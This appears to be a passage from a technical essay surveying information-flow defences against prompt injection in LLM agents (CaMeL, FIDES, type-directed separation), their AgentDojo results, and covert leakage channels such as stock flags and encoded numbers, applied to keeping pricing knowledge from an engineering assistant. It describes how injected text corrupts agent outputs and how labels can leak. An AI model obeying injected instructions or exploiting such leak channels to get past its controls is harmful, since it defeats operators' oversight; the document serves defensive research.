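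Willison made one exception, letting the quarantined model send back an answer from a fixed set of categories once the controller has checked that the answer belongs to the set. He called his own design "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

The two-model design stopped hidden instructions from making the assistant use a new tool, but they could still corrupt the data. If the quarantined model had to find Bob's address in some meeting notes, an attacker's text in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, a system that adds labels to the two-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who wants to send Bob a meeting reminder and whose last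 email contains Bob's address.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter starts running the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels, which record where a value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
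3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an answer, which has to be in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If the user's settings don't include the address, the software can ask the user to approve it.

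The privileged model finishes writing its program before the email is opened, so nothing in the email can add a step. The model also never receives the address.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planning model works one step at a time and can read some tool results. When part of a result has a stricter label than anything the planner has read so far, the software replaces that part with a variable name. The planner can then query a separate model about the hidden text and specify the type of answer, such as yes or no.

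FIDES ranks these types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers at the bottom, through lists of options, to free text at the top. A policy can let the planner act on one yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. The separate model extracts the date and names, and the software sends them straight to the calendar.

Costa and colleagues chose not to enforce noninterference because it would stop an agent that had read anything confidential from using almost any tool with effects that outsiders can see. FIDES controls direct copying of data, so someone who watched the order of the agent's tool calls could still infer a little about the confidential data.

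Other designs mainly restrict the types of data that reach the model. In a pattern Willison describes, a separate model reads each file in a collection and returns only whether it is relevant. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner receive only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. Its shopping assistant never reads customer reviews. It receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The scores allow 11 × 11 = 121 possible answers, or just under 7 bits per review.

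### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks hidden in some of the data. After discarding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent with no flow control. No attacks succeeded when labels and policies were enforced, but the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

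| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no flow control | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Tasks completed, labels and policies but nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Tasks completed, FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks in which the right steps depend on the data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The results in the second row are low because labels spread. Once the agent has read one untrusted item, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies block it. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding the item from the model. It beat the agent in the second row by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model.

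CaMeL can interfere even more with ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival system completed 59. This falls far short of the CaMeL paper's claim, quoted by Willison, that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Since the result comes from a competitor, the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

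In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents that send each other work. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models. Giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the average to 0.2%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but they warn that stronger attacks might.

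In all the remaining attacks, one agent put text from a tool into its instructions to another, which treated the whole message as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, after which no attack succeeded. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The fix lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. If stronger models keep losing less, the drop caused by flow control will continue to shrink as models improve.

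Other researchers have looked for weaknesses in the enforcement itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python features such as error handling prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a purpose-built language. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that labels achieve noninterference for one particular program. It also gives a second program that leaks one bit of a secret because the labels track the data but not which branch the program takes.

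### A forbidden subject instead of a hostile instruction

These systems are all designed to stop untrusted data from steering an agent's actions or sending secrets to outsiders. Excluding institutional knowledge is instead meant to keep a subject from reaching the planner at all. The heat-exchanger assistant would be both the planner and the component that must not receive the data.

The most useful part of the designs works whether or not a document contains an attack. In CaMeL, the planner never reads raw tool output, so a supplier's terms of sale can't reach it through that output. The labels and the software that enforces them also work in both cases.

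FIDES would need a different setting to keep a forbidden subject from the model. It can hide data that is untrusted or confidential, but in their experiments Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data. They handled confidentiality by checking where the agent tried to send data, and by then the planner might already have read it. Better models don't solve this problem, because even if GPT-5.5 can apparently read many hostile instructions without obeying them, any model that reads a forbidden price has already received it.

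The designs also trust the user's request completely and pass it straight to the planner. The request is one of the main ways the assistant acquires institutional knowledge, so somebody would still have to rewrite the brief in physical terms. The same applies to requests from other agents. Suppose a purchasing agent tells the assistant that the board will probably refuse anything over 50,000. The separate data channel would catch the figure if it came from a tool, but not if the purchasing agent was relying on what it learned in training about how boards behave, because its words would then carry no label.

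The planner also needs descriptions of its tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of every tool's output, because CaMeL's planner writes its program before it receives any output. A description that lists "minimum order", "payment terms" and "quote valid until" would teach the assistant a little about purchasing before its first lookup.

The largest difference concerns the second, quarantined model. Jacob and colleagues let it read any source because it can't act, which is acceptable when the concern is prompt injection. But the operator was trying to avoid building a model that reads supplier contracts all day and needs institutional knowledge to understand them. The second model therefore has to be harmless or keep no memory of what it reads, and preferably both.

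It would help if the software started the second model afresh for every question and the developer kept its records out of any later training. Willison notes that the second model can also be smaller than the planner, because extracting a value is easier than planning. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design in which the reading agent receives little beyond the untrusted data and the required format of the answer, so it would have little information about what the planner is doing. If the supplier's catalogue is already a database, the operator can use an ordinary query instead of a second model.

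### What a supplier lookup reveals

Suppose the assistant can look up a tube by a random catalogue number. The software returns the conductivity of the metal, three dimensions and whether the tube is in stock. It withholds everything else, including the price and the supplier's name. It also rounds every number to one of a fixed set of values, which limits how much information each answer can carry.

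| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity | 256 | 8 |
| Outer diameter | 32 | 5 |
| Wall thickness | 16 | 4 |
| Length | 64 | 6 |
| In stock | 2 | 1 |
| **Whole answer** | 16.8 million | 24 |

Twenty-four bits can hold three characters of plain text. Without rounding, the four measurements could take up 64 bits each, or 257 bits in total with the stock flag. With rounding, a job with 20 lookups would reveal at most 480 bits, or 60 characters, and nearly all of that is engineering data the assistant is supposed to have.

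The measurements of a given tube don't change, so after the first lookup only the stock flag can give the assistant new information. Each flag carries at most one bit, but a long-running assistant can check it many times. Checking 200 tubes every hour for a year would produce 200 × 8,760 = 1,752,000 flags, which could in principle carry 219,000 characters of text. The real amount would be much lower because stock changes slowly. If each flag changes at random about once a month, an hourly check carries only 0.015 bits on average, or about 26,000 bits (3,300 characters) over the year for all 200 tubes.

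These records would reveal a good deal about the market, including which sizes sell fastest and on which day deliveries arrive. If many sizes run out every March, the cause might be public buyers spending the last of their budgets. If every nickel alloy runs out in the same week, something has probably happened to the supply of nickel. An assistant without institutional knowledge might never think of budgets, but it could still learn to predict the March shortages, and it might later work out their cause from a single leaked page about public spending.

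Whether the lookup satisfies noninterference depends on what the operator wants to protect. The answers stay the same if only the prices in the database change, but the stock flag may change if the number of tubes sold changes, so the lookup leaks information about sales. Proving noninterference for the prices wouldn't prevent the assistant from working out the pattern in March, because it would be reasoning from data it was allowed to have. Goguen and Meseguer deliberately left such inferences out of their theory.

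The operator can reduce the leak by updating the flags once a week or by limiting the number of lookups. A better remedy is to have the assistant write a program, as CaMeL's planner does, that finds the tubes in stock, simulates a condenser with each and keeps the best. The software runs the program and reports only the winner, which reveals at most log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits, compared with 200 bits for the full set of flags. If the report goes straight to an engineer, the assistant receives no information about the stock.

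Persistent memory makes the limits harder to enforce because the software has to keep labels and a running count between jobs. *SPA* (2026) extends flow control to agents that persist across several requests, and tests it on a version of AgentDojo in which requests build on earlier ones.

### Wrong labels and free text

Flow control depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so their results show how well the enforcement works when the labels are right. For institutional knowledge, nobody has a complete list of attacks from which to derive the labels.

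A field with the wrong label leaks on every call, while a filter that misses one page in a hundred leaks only occasionally. Type checks catch some mistakes. If a supplier enters "6 m, or 12 m on orders over 50" as a length, the software will reject it because it isn't a number. But it will accept a number from 1 to 5 in a field called "class", even if the operator thinks the number means corrosion resistance and the supplier uses it for discounts.

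Cautious labelling also has a drawback, as the second row of the AgentDojo table shows. If a whole datasheet is labelled commercial because of one line about delivery charges, the assistant loses access to the corrosion data on the same page. Labelling each field separately avoids this but takes more work.

Free text is the hardest case. A remark such as "not suitable for brackish water" could prevent an expensive failure, but the same field might contain a salesman's phone number. The quarantined model could replace the remark with a choice from a list of fresh, brackish and sea water. That works for warnings the operator expected. A note that one batch has cracked at the bends fits none of the choices, so the list needs another option that refers the matter to an engineer.

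Any text can also be written as a single very large number, which a capable model might decode. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent an attacker from encoding a message in one, but they allow whole numbers of any size, on the grounds that a number can't contain an instruction. To keep a subject from the model, the operator would have to limit the size of each number too.

### Release by human decision

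Sometimes the assistant will need information that its labels forbid, and a person will have to decide whether to release it. Similarly, agents that handle email already ask the user to approve risky actions. Willison expects people to get tired of these requests and click "OK" to everything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES that is meant to reduce the number of requests. It asks for approval only when a tool call fails a policy check, and it takes the policies into account when planning so that fewer calls fail.

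Deciding whether to release a fact to the assistant is harder than deciding whether to approve an email. The person approving an email can read the recipient's address and the text, but someone releasing a delivery date has to consider what it could reveal in combination with related facts that other people may have released last month (the aggregation problem). The assistant also keeps a released fact for the rest of the job, or longer if it has persistent memory.

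A firm can make some of these decisions before the job starts. It might let the assistant learn whether a part will arrive within 12 weeks, but never the date or the reason for a delay. The software can then answer yes or no without asking anyone. People would handle only requests that no rule covers, and the software would record what they released. It would help if the assistant chose its requests from a form, because a written argument for seeing the client's budget could sway the person deciding, which is the kind of influence the restrictions are meant to prevent.

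### Work that can't be done blind

These designs don't work for some tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the planner sometimes can't decide on its next step without seeing the untrusted content. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES mostly blocks these tasks, as intended.

The heat-exchanger assistant would have the same trouble with a permit. If the permit sets a temperature limit, the software can pass on the number. But if the engineer wants an application to the water authority, numbers and options won't be enough, because the assistant has to understand what the authority wants to know. The operator can give that job to a person or a different system, or release the material and accept that the assistant will learn from it. Flow control doesn't remove this conflict, but the operator will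 notice it because the task fails until somebody decides.

The papers that introduce these systems measure whether attacks succeed and whether agents finish their tasks. They don't test whether the systems can keep information about a subject from reaching the planner, which none of the systems was designed to do. The AgentDojo scores are therefore only a rough guide to how much such a restriction would reduce task completion.

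In a fairly simple first test, the operator would make two copies of the supplier's database with different prices, replay the same recorded lookups on both, and compare everything that reached the assistant. Any difference would be a leak. Testing for inference would take longer. After several months of simulated jobs, researchers could ask the assistant which tubes will run out next and compare its answers with those of a copy that had started that morning.
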